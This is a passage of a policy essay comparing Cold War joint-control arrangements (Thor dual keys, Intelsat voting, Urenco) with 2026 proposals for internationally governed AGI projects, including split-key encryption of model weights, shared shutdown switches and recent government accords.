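Competition was especially awkward for Intelsat because it could not charge different prices to different countries. Suppose a circuit cost $100 everywhere and a rival offered one between New York and London for $60. To keep its customers on that route, Intelsat would have had to match the price there and also on routes to poor countries where it had no rival. Poorer members would have benefited, but the investors, most of them from rich countries, would have earned less on every route. Meanwhile, the end of the Cold War had removed much of Washington's political reason for subsidising calls.

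By the late 1990s American officials wanted to turn the organisation into an ordinary company. In *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*, Jack Gleason (1997) told senators that Intelsat's success had created a need to rethink its structure. A 1999 committee report to the U.S. Senate called rapid privatisation an "imperative" and recommended ending Comsat's special legal status too. Intelsat moved five satellites into a separate Dutch company, New Skies, in 1998, and Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained, and its treaty, INTELSAT's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, includes a "lifeline connectivity obligation" meant to protect service to customers in poor or badly connected countries.

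### How much influence the allies had

According to Forethought, the committee took most of its decisions unanimously. The Americans might have adjusted their proposals until everyone was content, or the others might equally not have bothered to oppose a member that held most of the votes and nearly all the expertise. Under the treaty, members also had to try for unanimity before voting, so we would expect a mostly unanimous record in either case.

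Other members may have deferred to Comsat, since a member that expects to lose a vote has little reason to ask for one. Comsat wrote the budgets and the technical recommendations, and in the early phases it could wait 60 days and then rely on three friendly countries. Other members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but Comsat had to approve those chosen. *International Satellite Communications and the Law*, a law review article, describes Comsat as the "dominant participant" even in the negotiations that set up the committee.

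On the other hand, Comsat needed another 12.5 votes to pass a proposal. It had little reason to propose anything the Europeans would jointly reject, so they could have influenced proposals before the committee saw them. Such influence would not appear in the minutes of the committee's votes, but it might appear in Comsat's internal papers.

Open conflicts are better evidence of members' influence than the voting record. The United States got the orbit it wanted, but its partners benefited from cheaper ground stations, so it is hard to tell whether they gave way or agreed. European governments rejected an American plan for military use, and it did not go ahead, although it had other problems too. The renegotiation is the clearest case because the United States gave up things it wanted to keep, including the ban on regional systems, which it had proposed to continue.

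The allies received more than the 1964 text had promised, but late. The definitive agreements came into force three years after the target date, and Comsat managed the system for another six years. Under the treaty, the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so delay helped the Americans. When Comsat handed over, it had run the network for about 15 years, and the most important technical choices had been made long before. Forethought thinks the United States knowingly traded long-term influence for speed and control at the start, and the State Department's papers support this.

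The promise to renegotiate was credible because it set dates and made the United States responsible for calling the conference. The Americans also had practical reasons to keep it. Members could leave on three months' notice if they paid what they owed, and the international telephone network the United States had built would be of little use to it without them. By contrast, when Truman's successor declined to renew his private assurance to Attlee about the bomb, Britain had no way to impose consequences for the refusal.

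Countries outside the founding group got the least from the first bargain. The cap limited all later members together to 17 percent of the votes, less than the combined share of Britain, France and West Germany in 1964. The one-country-one-vote Assembly improved the later members' standing after 1973, but the equal-pricing rule probably helped them more.

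## Which features kept joint control real

Joint control was real where one party's refusal would have stopped the others for as long as it mattered. The table below includes the American promises to Britain about the use of the bomb because they illustrate the position of a partner without a key.

| Arrangement | Who could act alone | Who could stop it | How a breach would be noticed | What happened under strain |
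|---|---|---|---|---|
| American promises to Britain, from 1943 | The United States | Nobody, except by persuasion | London might hear in time, or afterwards | Washington weakened consent to consultation |
| Thor in Britain | Nobody, unless a British crew got round the American key | Either government | Officers of both countries served at every launch site | Each side readied its own half in 1962; the United States later ended its support |
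| American bombs on allied alert aircraft, before coded locks | The allied pilot, if he got past the guard | The ally, by grounding the aircraft; the United States, by force | The guard would see the aircraft leave | Congress objected, and Kennedy halted new weapons and ordered locks |
| Jupiters in Italy and Turkey | Nobody could launch; the United States could withdraw them | Either government could stop a launch; the hosts could only delay withdrawal | Officers of both countries served at the sites, but the hosts could not see the secret bargain | Washington traded the missiles away |
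| Locked American bombs at allied bases | Nobody, if the mission used the host's aircraft | The United States, with the code; the host, with its aircraft | American guards stayed with the bombs | No war has tested it |
| Urenco | No government could approve an export; each ran its own security | Any of the three, for exports | Exports came before the committee, but copied papers did not | Khan took the designs; the Dutch gave way over Brazil |
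| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | The United States, on ordinary matters | The United States; Western Europe as a bloc, on major matters | Budgets and contracts passed through the committee | The United States gave up its majority, three years late |

With seven arrangements and about as many possible explanations, comparing whole arrangements cannot separate the causes. Comparing parts of a single arrangement is more useful, because most things stayed the same and one thing differed. For example, Britain and the United States each had a veto over the same Thor missile, and Urenco had to protect both uranium and drawings.

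### Keys and the people who held them

A key worked best when it controlled a step that nobody could skip. A Thor missile could not launch without its RAF crew, and its warhead could not be armed without the American officer's key. Britain's wartime right of consent controlled no such step, and Washington dropped it when it became inconvenient. Europe's dependence on American rockets gave Washington similar power over Intelsat's members without a formal key.

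Whether a step can be skipped depends partly on engineering, and the engineers sometimes got it wrong. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), which draws on declassified records and interviews with RAF officers, reports that in 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the slot for the American key. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault in every missile, and both governments played the incident down. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to close the gaps.

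Control over an essential step also gives a partner little power if the others can achieve the same purpose another way. If the Dutch refused to take part in a nuclear strike, their aircraft would stay on the ground, but an American submarine could still fire a low-yield warhead. The Dutch had the same problem in Urenco, where their partners could have enriched Brazil's uranium without them.

Having its own staff on site made it harder for a government's partner to breach the agreement, but how much harder depended on how many staff there were and what job they did. The Thor agreement gave both governments a veto over launch, but the British had far more people there to defend theirs. Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in the launch. They are less sure about the American veto, because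 the missiles never had coded locks and British crews could perhaps have armed them.

In October 1962 Kennedy worried that somebody might fire the Jupiters in Turkey without authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let that happen. He could carry out this order only because his men were at the sites. An American guard also stood beside each bomb on an allied alert aircraft, but if the pilot had started to take off, the guard could have done little except shoot.

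*The U S Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of research from the National Security Archive, quotes an American official named Pender, who thought a coded lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main motive for trying. Locks and guards worked better together than either did alone, since guards could report a seizure and the lock gave Washington time to respond. The combination suited stored bombs better than weapons such as the Genie air defence rocket, which OpEdNews lists among those that had to leave American custody as soon as fighting was near.

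People on site also have to report what they see to somebody who can act. When Air Marshal Cross readied nearly all the Thors during the Cuban missile crisis, he apparently did not consult the Americans. American officers in Britain must have known, and Cross expected them to tell Strategic Air Command. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Twigge and Scott quote, found no sign that senior officials in Washington knew. In the Netherlands, Veerman's warnings about Khan reached his employer and the security service, but neither told the British or the Germans.

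The cases also differ in what happened if a party did nothing. If London had sent no order, the Thors would not have been launched. Under a promise to consult, silence from London would not have stopped the United States from acting, and an objection would have had consequences for Britain. During the crisis Kennedy promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic. Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned ministers that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". He thought a request for more time would only persuade Kennedy that Britain had wanted to "chicken out".

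An RAF crew without orders could block a launch by doing nothing. Urenco's unanimity rule similarly blocks uranium exports until all three governments agree. Under Intelsat's 60-day rule, however, delay lowered the number of votes the Americans needed.

When inaction counts as refusal, a surprise attack could leave one government unable to answer and its ally unable to use the weapon, just when both might want to. This is why Canada agreed to emergency exceptions to its veto. The rule is easier to accept for exports, which can usually wait a month.

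### What can be counted and what can be copied

Warheads and satellites are easy to count. If one of the 60 Thor warheads had gone missing, its guards would have known within hours. Information is harder to track, and Urenco is the clearest example because it had to protect both uranium and information. Inspectors could weigh the uranium and compare it with the accounts, but Khan could take reports home, and nothing was missing once he returned them.

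However, counting weapons establishes only where they are. The Americans knew where every bomb on an alert aircraft was, but members of Congress still called the custody "fictional" because an allied pilot sat a few feet away. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". The locks changed who could use a bomb quickly, though the bombs remained as scarce and countable as before.

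One scarce essential part may be enough to sustain joint control. Intelsat shared its inventions fairly freely and still remained a single system for several years, because the United States kept control of its rockets and the secrets of building them.

Black-box supply applied the same idea to Urenco's centrifuges. It protects the designs but does not restrain a partner that lawfully has the machines, as the British submarine plan shows.

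Limiting know-how also makes the other partners depend on the few who have it, as Intelsat's members depended on Comsat. In the last days of the Cuban missile crisis, Macmillan's private secretary had to ask the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey, although London had already offered to immobilise its own Thor missiles. Secrecy protects the technology, but a partner that knows so little can hardly help to decide, even though it can refuse to take part.

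The literature on dual-use agreements partly supports this. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but that governments must balance it against the risk of exposing secrets. Partners in a joint plant or missile base are already on site, so they need less physical inspection than the states in those agreements. The Khan affair suggests that they need more checks on who reads which documents, and perhaps a rule that lets foreign partners question staff directly.

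### Why the strongest party accepted limits

The United States made its concessions when it needed British launch sites after Sputnik and when it needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies for its satellites. The concessions ended as those needs faded. American long-range missiles replaced Thor, Polaris submarines replaced the Jupiters, and after the Cold War Washington saw less reason to support Intelsat.

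Wasil and colleagues also find that benefits attract states to an agreement, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with civilian nuclear power. In most of the cases here, however, the supplier had to be persuaded, because it already had the technology and could have kept it to itself.

The supplier's gain explains why an arrangement began and ended better than it explains whether the partner's veto worked. The United States wanted British bomber bases at least as much as it wanted Thor sites, yet Britain got a key for the missiles and only a promise about the bombers. This was probably because a key for the bombers would have taken more freedom from Washington. American law already required it to keep the Thor warheads, so without shared control there would have been no Thor force under British command. The bombers were already American, and a British key would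 have reduced the control Washington had over them.

Thor was also a small part of American strength. Twigge and Scott estimate that the United States had about 5,000 warheads able to strike the Soviet Union in October 1962, so the 60 on Thors were just over one percent of the total. The Multilateral Force would also have left the main American arsenal outside the joint veto. The American armed forces built their own satellite network when Washington shared one with other countries.

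No supplier in these cases gave a partner a veto over its main capability. Britain came closest to doing so as a customer, under Project E, and stopped when it had enough bombs of its own. Urenco's founders went further in the civilian field by putting all their commercial enrichment into the partnership, but Britain apparently kept its military option.

### The partner's alternatives

A partner is more likely to stay in a joint arrangement when it has no alternative. Western European governments accepted American control of Intelsat in 1964 because they could not launch satellites themselves, and they became much less willing to rely on a single system once they could. France, by contrast, would not let the United States deploy nuclear weapons for any forces on French territory unless France had primary control, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the sharing debates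 of 1960. France was already testing its own bomb and was in a position to refuse.

A partner without alternatives gets poor terms. Italy and Turkey had no missiles of their own to replace the Jupiters, so they lost their keys and relied instead on submarines that an American president could use without their consent. Urenco's three founders had all already developed centrifuges, and each got an equal vote. The partnership has lasted since 1970. The partners had built plants that depended on one another, and a country that left would still have been bound by its promises on secrecy and weapons.

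Arrangements seem to have been more stable when partners had weak alternatives to joint control, and more equal when they had strong ones. Urenco was both stable and equal, at least for civilian fuel, because every partner stood to lose a lot by leaving. This is a single case, though, and Britain's request will test whether the balance holds when one founder wants something the partnership was not built for.

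The balance of power also affects how fast governments can agree. Drawing on the history of international institutions, Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that agreement on a new technology tends to be hard when a few states have clearly unequal stakes or much more expertise. Intelsat looks like a counterexample, because the Americans were far ahead and the founders still signed within two years of the act that created Comsat. Forethought thinks the inequality helped, since the Europeans had little reason to hold out for a better deal.

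Both views may be right, depending on how many governments are involved. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months. Intelsat also began with 19 members, but it had about 69 by the time it renegotiated its constitution. The conferences took 27 months to agree on a text, which took almost two more years to come into force. Inequality can speed up a bargain among a few states that want access, but it is less likely to speed up an agreement meant to bind everyone.

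### Dates fixed in advance

Cihon and colleagues recommend periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. They worry that a central institution may otherwise adapt too slowly, and that a badly designed one may block something better. Intelsat's founders provided for one renegotiation.

A date for renegotiation helps whichever side expects to be stronger by then. Intelsat's deadline suited the Europeans because, according to Forethought, everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. Thor's five-year term worked against Britain, because by the end of it the United States had better missiles and Britain had less to bargain with.

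Fixed dates also work better for handling a partner's departure than for handling a change of purpose. The Treaty of Almelo has careful rules for departure, but the Dutch government and the International Panel on Fissile Materials disagree about whether the partners could refuse a founder's military request.

### A single launch and a continuing business

Each arrangement shared something different. Thor and Jupiter gave the ally a veto over launching, but hardly ever the ability to use the weapons on its own. An ally came close to that ability only when its aircraft stood loaded before the bombs had locks, or after an American had handed over a bomb, and neither situation was the purpose of the arrangement. Urenco gave its partners a working technology but restricted what they could do with it and whom they could supply. Intelsat's members shared the funding and many of the decisions, but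 the rockets remained American.

A veto suits a single act such as a missile launch, because once one officer refuses, nothing more needs to be decided. A continuing business needs new decisions every month about budgets, staff, repairs and security, and a veto can only block decisions, not make them. Wasil and colleagues report that bodies that decide by consensus are prone to gridlock. Their example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls. Russia has blocked updates to the Arrangement's lists, and the other members have no formal way to expel it.

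Urenco's Joint Committee has the same weakness when a government is careless about security. Intelsat avoided deadlock with weighted votes and the 60-day rule, but only by making it easier for the Americans to go ahead. There may be no voting rule that protects every partner and still lets the business run. A partnership can reduce the problem by requiring unanimity for the few acts that are hard to undo, such as exporting a centrifuge, and a majority for the rest. Intelsat's list of 14 major decisions was a version of this, but the United States held too many votes for control over ordinary decisions to be shared.

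Governments can also share control over the use of weapons without sharing control over the force itself. Launching a Thor missile required two governments, but running the force depended mostly on Washington. Similarly, a country that hosts NATO's nuclear bombs can refuse to fly them, but the United States decides how many there are, what kind they are and whether they stay.

### How far the evidence goes

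The cases are few and not independent. Four of the seven arrangements in the table involved the same American government, Atomic Energy Act and alliance, and the United States supplied the essential part in every case but Urenco. A pattern across the nuclear cases may therefore reflect American habits and Cold War politics more than anything about dual keys.

All the main partners were allies. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat in 1964, and the rivals in the treaties that Wasil and colleagues study each kept their own weapons. No case here shows whether two governments that expect to fight each other could share one dangerous object, and trust among the allies may explain some of the control that the locks seem to have provided.

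No pair of officers ever turned their keys in a war, and there is no known case of one government ordering its officer to withhold a key while the other wanted to launch. The evidence comes from engineering, procedures and alerts. It can show that a veto was physically possible, but not whether a lone American officer in Lincolnshire would have withheld his key from a British crew who believed that missiles were on their way.

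The public record also makes the arrangements look safer than they were. Both governments played down the accidental arming of the Thor missile, and the Dutch kept the full report on Khan secret for a quarter of a century. Other failures may still be secret. This matters most for the arrangements that seem to have worked, because outsiders could not tell a veto that was secretly bypassed from one that held.

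Failed attempts at joint control are easy to overlook because they left no institution to study. The Multilateral Force was never formed, Britain never got its Genie rockets, and the wartime allies never completed a full replacement for the Quebec Agreement. Britain turned down American bombs in 1949 because it would have had to curtail its own programme. Most of these attempts ended before anybody had to design a lock or a voting rule, because a government would not accept the limits or the cost. They suggest that the supplier's gain and the partner's alternatives mattered more than the surviving cases indicate, because those two factors largely decided whether there was anything to control jointly.

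## Proposals to apply these models to AI

The research organisation Forethought published the most detailed plan for jointly controlled AI in January 2026, after its 2025 report on Intelsat. The plan takes its voting rules from Intelsat and adds locks, which Intelsat never had. Two older proposals borrow more from the F-35 fighter programme and from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. No government has adopted any of the three proposals.

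### Forethought's plan

Writers who wanted governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together had usually cited CERN or the Manhattan Project as models. AGI here means an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. In its 2025 report, Forethought argued that AGI would mainly be a commercial product, so a satellite business was a closer match than a laboratory or a weapons programme. The report did not propose a design, and it left open who would join, how members would divide the votes, and whether anything could hold a member to its promises once it had gained a decisive lead.

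Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) addresses these questions and has a draft treaty attached. Forethought calls the note work in progress, does not currently plan to pursue the research and expects many of the details to be wrong. However, the note is one of the few proposals specific enough for readers to check the arithmetic.

Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding states. Five of them, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, to make China more likely to join later. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy shares.

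Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, the usual measure of the computing used to train a model. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would be "in good standing" and would get a small free stake, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

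Forethought wants one project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. It also wants to prevent any single country from controlling that AGI, because it fears an AI-enabled dictatorship. These aims are in tension. If the United States holds most of the shares in a monopoly, the protection against an American dictatorship depends on the voting rules and the locks.

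The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so at that cost the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion, or about $19 billion each. Outside buyers would pay $230 billion. Somebody would also have to cover the $100 billion that corresponds to the free stakes.

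The other democracies would form a bloc before talking to Washington, as the Europeans did in 1964. They would have more leverage than the Europeans had, because they could threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need. Forethought thinks governments would be more likely to make such threats if they believed AI was about to improve explosively. But it thinks American leaders will more likely see AI as a very big technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which it expects would make a joint project less likely.

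### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Forethought would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population, and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, as it could in Intelsat's early years.

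Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). If countries held all 100 points, the United States would need another 14.7 to reach two-thirds. The other founders have 15 in total, so nearly all of them would have to agree to supply those points. The United States could also get them from outside countries, without its co-founders' support.

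If companies bought the 23 points, those points would carry no votes. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could pass a two-thirds vote alone. Its share might be higher, because it is unclear whether the free stakes for countries in good standing carry votes. Most of those countries would receive a few hundredths of a point, and only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the governing board. If the free stakes carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6 percent.

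| Who holds the 23 points | American share if countries in good standing vote | American share if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of them | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies hold all of them, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The bottom row would probably apply on the first day, before the project had sold any shares to outsiders. Some of the most important decisions, such as the choice of company, would come early. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote is also enough to turn away a new member, rule that a country is no longer in good standing or amend the treaty. Washington could therefore refuse countries whose share purchases would dilute its votes. If it admitted them and the countries in good standing did vote, it would fall below two-thirds once the newcomers held just over one point.

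The note guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, since Forethought meant the treaty to spell out the proposal in more detail, but only the treaty would bind governments.

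Basing the two-thirds majority on all shares, including those without votes, would also help. The United States would then always need 14.7 points from others. If companies held the 23 points, the eight other founders could together block a major decision, because the United States and the countries in good standing would have only 62 points.

Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be interim. The members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's fixed date suited allies who expected the American lead to shrink, but five years after AGI, a country with most of the votes and half the computers might be much stronger than when it signed. Forethought conceded in 2025 that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow.

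### Splitting the key to the weights

Forethought worries that the United States might ignore the voting rules and take full control of the data centres after the project had built AGI. If the technology allows, the project would therefore encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that unlocking the weights would require six of the nine to agree.

One way to do this is threshold encryption. Ordinary encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key, a very long number, can read it. A threshold scheme splits the key into shares and sets how many shares are needed to unlock the data. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a number like this.

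Suppose that Canada, Japan and Germany want any two of them to be able to recover a key, and that the key is 7.

1. A dealer whom they all trust picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x.
2. The dealer gives each government one point on the line. Canada gets (1, 10), Japan gets (2, 13) and Germany gets (3, 16). The dealer then destroys the key and the equation.
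3. Canada and Germany compare their points. The line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so it crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7, and they have the key.
4. Japan tries alone. Lines through (2, 13) can cross the axis anywhere, so its point does not give it the key.

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which removes the clues that small whole numbers would give about the key. To require six of nine shares, the dealer would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Governments that didn't trust any dealer could generate the shares jointly. In some schemes, each holder does part of the unlocking with its own share, so nobody assembles the whole key.

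The Thor arrangement was stricter, because a launch always needed both keys.

| | Thor | Encrypted weights in Forethought's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 2 | 9 |
| Consents needed | 2 | 6 |
| Can one government stop the use? | Yes, either one | No, it takes four |
| Can the others go ahead without the United States? | No | Yes, if six of them agree |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The missile stays on the ground | The weights stay locked |

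Forethought's rule removes the single-government veto, which makes deadlock less likely. If each government had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, two keyholders would both agree 64 percent of the time and nine would all agree 13 percent of the time. At least six of the nine would agree 91 percent of the time. Three governments could also lose their shares without permanently locking everyone out.

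The United States would have the most reason to object. Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine governments, 28 leave out the United States. Any of these groups could unlock the weights against American wishes if it had a copy of the encrypted files, and with half of the project's computers outside the United States, it might also have somewhere to run the model. The voting rules, by contrast, let the United States block any major decision, because none can reach two-thirds without American votes. None of the historical suppliers deliberately gave its partners the power to use its main technology independently, and the United States seems unlikely to be the first.

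A different split would match the votes. The key, 7, could be split into 4, which the United States keeps, and 3, which the eight other founders hold in shares so that any five of them can recover it. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five other founders. The United States could block it alone, as it could with Thor, and any four of the other founders could block it together.

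Splitting the key does not protect weights that are already decrypted. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the company that trains the model works with readable weights from the start. A split key would therefore protect the weights only after the company had encrypted the finished version and deleted every other copy. Once six governments had unlocked them, control would depend on the security of the data centre, much as control of an American bomb depended on the allied pilot once the guards had released it.

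### Shared shutdown switches

Forethought would also spread the data centres across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and give the leaders of all nine founders access to "kill switches". It does not settle whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could stop the project by itself, although it could not block a vote or the unlocking of the weights. If several leaders had to agree, a government that had seized a data centre might disconnect the switch before they agreed.

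A shutdown switch also works in the opposite way from a Thor key, because the data centre keeps running if nobody acts. The founders would have to notice a breach and then shut down machines in a building controlled by the government they were trying to stop.

A permit that expired would avoid some of this. The chips might run for a week at a time and stop unless enough founders renewed the permit. Cutting the connection would then stop the chips instead of letting them run without the other founders' consent. The host could still try to alter the chips, so the other founders would want their own staff in the building, as both governments had at the Thor sites.

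The draft treaty keeps the rule that half of the computing must be on American territory, and puts the other half in one or more founding countries. It leaves out the switches and the encrypted weights.

### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States lead a partnership of allied governments and companies to train frontier models. He rejects CERN as a model because its science has little military use, which makes it much easier for rivals to take part. His main model is the programme that developed the F-35, the aircraft that Dutch crews now fly on NATO's nuclear mission. Allies joined in three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft. He mentions Intelsat only in a list of further examples.

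Belfield considers having members decide by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes partly weighted by contribution. He thinks each method risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to notify or consult the others and then decide by itself. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard, and the allies would have a claim on the proceeds but no control over the computers.

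The allies could still leave, and Belfield argues that this threat would oblige Washington to act in ways that most of them accepted. They might build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. The threat to leave would also weaken over time, because once the chips were installed in American data centres, a departing ally could withhold only future deliveries.

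The allies would gain information, because a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing it would use. Belfield argues that a surprise attack with advanced AI would be harder to prepare in secret if allies and companies had to cooperate. This is plausible, but an ally that learns of a plan it dislikes can only protest, publicise it or withdraw.

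Belfield also suggests that, after training a model, the partnership might send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in the member countries, which would run it for their own users. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. The licensed bodies would need monitoring to stop them from copying the weights or retraining the model for dangerous purposes. Each founding government of Urenco can veto such a transfer, but the allies in Belfield's proposal would have no formal right to do so.

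### MAGIC, the 2023 proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went much further. They proposed a single facility to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else in the world. Governments would make cloud companies stop any training run above a limit, which the paper suggested setting at 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, used about twenty times as many. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. MAGIC would begin by building safer systems about as capable as existing ones, and would stop if it could not prove them safe.

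The proposal uses CERN and ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, as models of a site that can keep a monopoly because it costs too much for others to copy. It cites the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as proof that the world can give up a technology. Its model for secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Soviet spies got into it, and Belfield names Klaus Fuchs as perhaps the most important.

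MAGIC has no voting rule or dual-key system. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, suggest that the United States and China might champion the idea, and offer Singapore as an example of a neutral site. The host state would have custody of the only advanced AI in the world, and they do not explain how the other members could stop it from seizing the facility.

The three proposals also differ on China. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would admit China as a later shareholder, with votes but no share of the key.

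### What governments had done by November 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promise internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord gives no other government a share in control. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

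Events that June had already shown how little control America's allies have. The American company Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Washington later lifted both restrictions (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The allies had been given access to Mythos, but neither custody of it nor a veto. American control of Thor's spare parts had put Britain in a similar position, but a missile without spares would have kept working for a while, whereas access to Mythos could end at once.

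Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect tighter restrictions if AI progress speeds up and the American lead grows. In that case, they think some countries' best option may be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Turkey had similar influence in 1963, when the Americans needed its bases.

On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, five of Forethought's nine founders, are among the signatories. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that an American official expected Germany and the Netherlands to follow within a week or so. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes promises to prevent theft and smuggling of sensitive technology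 and to act together against economic coercion and "supply chain disruptions". The declaration covers supply-chain security but not control of the models. It could weaken the allies' bargaining position, because a Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States would be hard to reconcile with it.

Other governments want more control over the models themselves. By October, 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, had signed a statement calling for measures to control frontier AI. The signatories include Australia and Canada but not Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds the statement promising but describes it as "just a call to action".

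*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a PYMNTS summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. This would give these countries a veto over sales in their own markets, but not over what the companies build or how Washington uses it. LaForge and Orr hope for a common agenda before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

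The United States and China have discussed warnings and made promises about their own conduct. In September they agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By mid-November their emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was still not working, and VOA reports that officials relied on direct contact.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Launching a Thor missile required both a British and an American officer. Under the Shenzhen agreement, each government would rely on its own personnel, and Bessent described no way for either side to check on the other.

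## Where the comparison with AI fails, and the replies

The proposals for joint AI projects borrow locks from nuclear missiles, voting rules from Intelsat and limits on use from Urenco. Many writers doubt that AI is similar enough to any of these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tend to list the same differences: AI is software, it changes unusually fast, private companies dominate it, outsiders find it hard to check what a system is doing, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

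Hatz defends the comparison anyway, because people use it for purposes that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed schemes, and point out that governments in the 1940s seriously discussed even an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but copying a lock or a voting rule requires closer similarity. A Thor key worked because the warhead could not be armed without it, and a lock on AI will work only if the AI cannot be used without unlocking it. Hatz's review also left out articles that recommended nothing, so most of the writers it covers had already found the comparison worth using.

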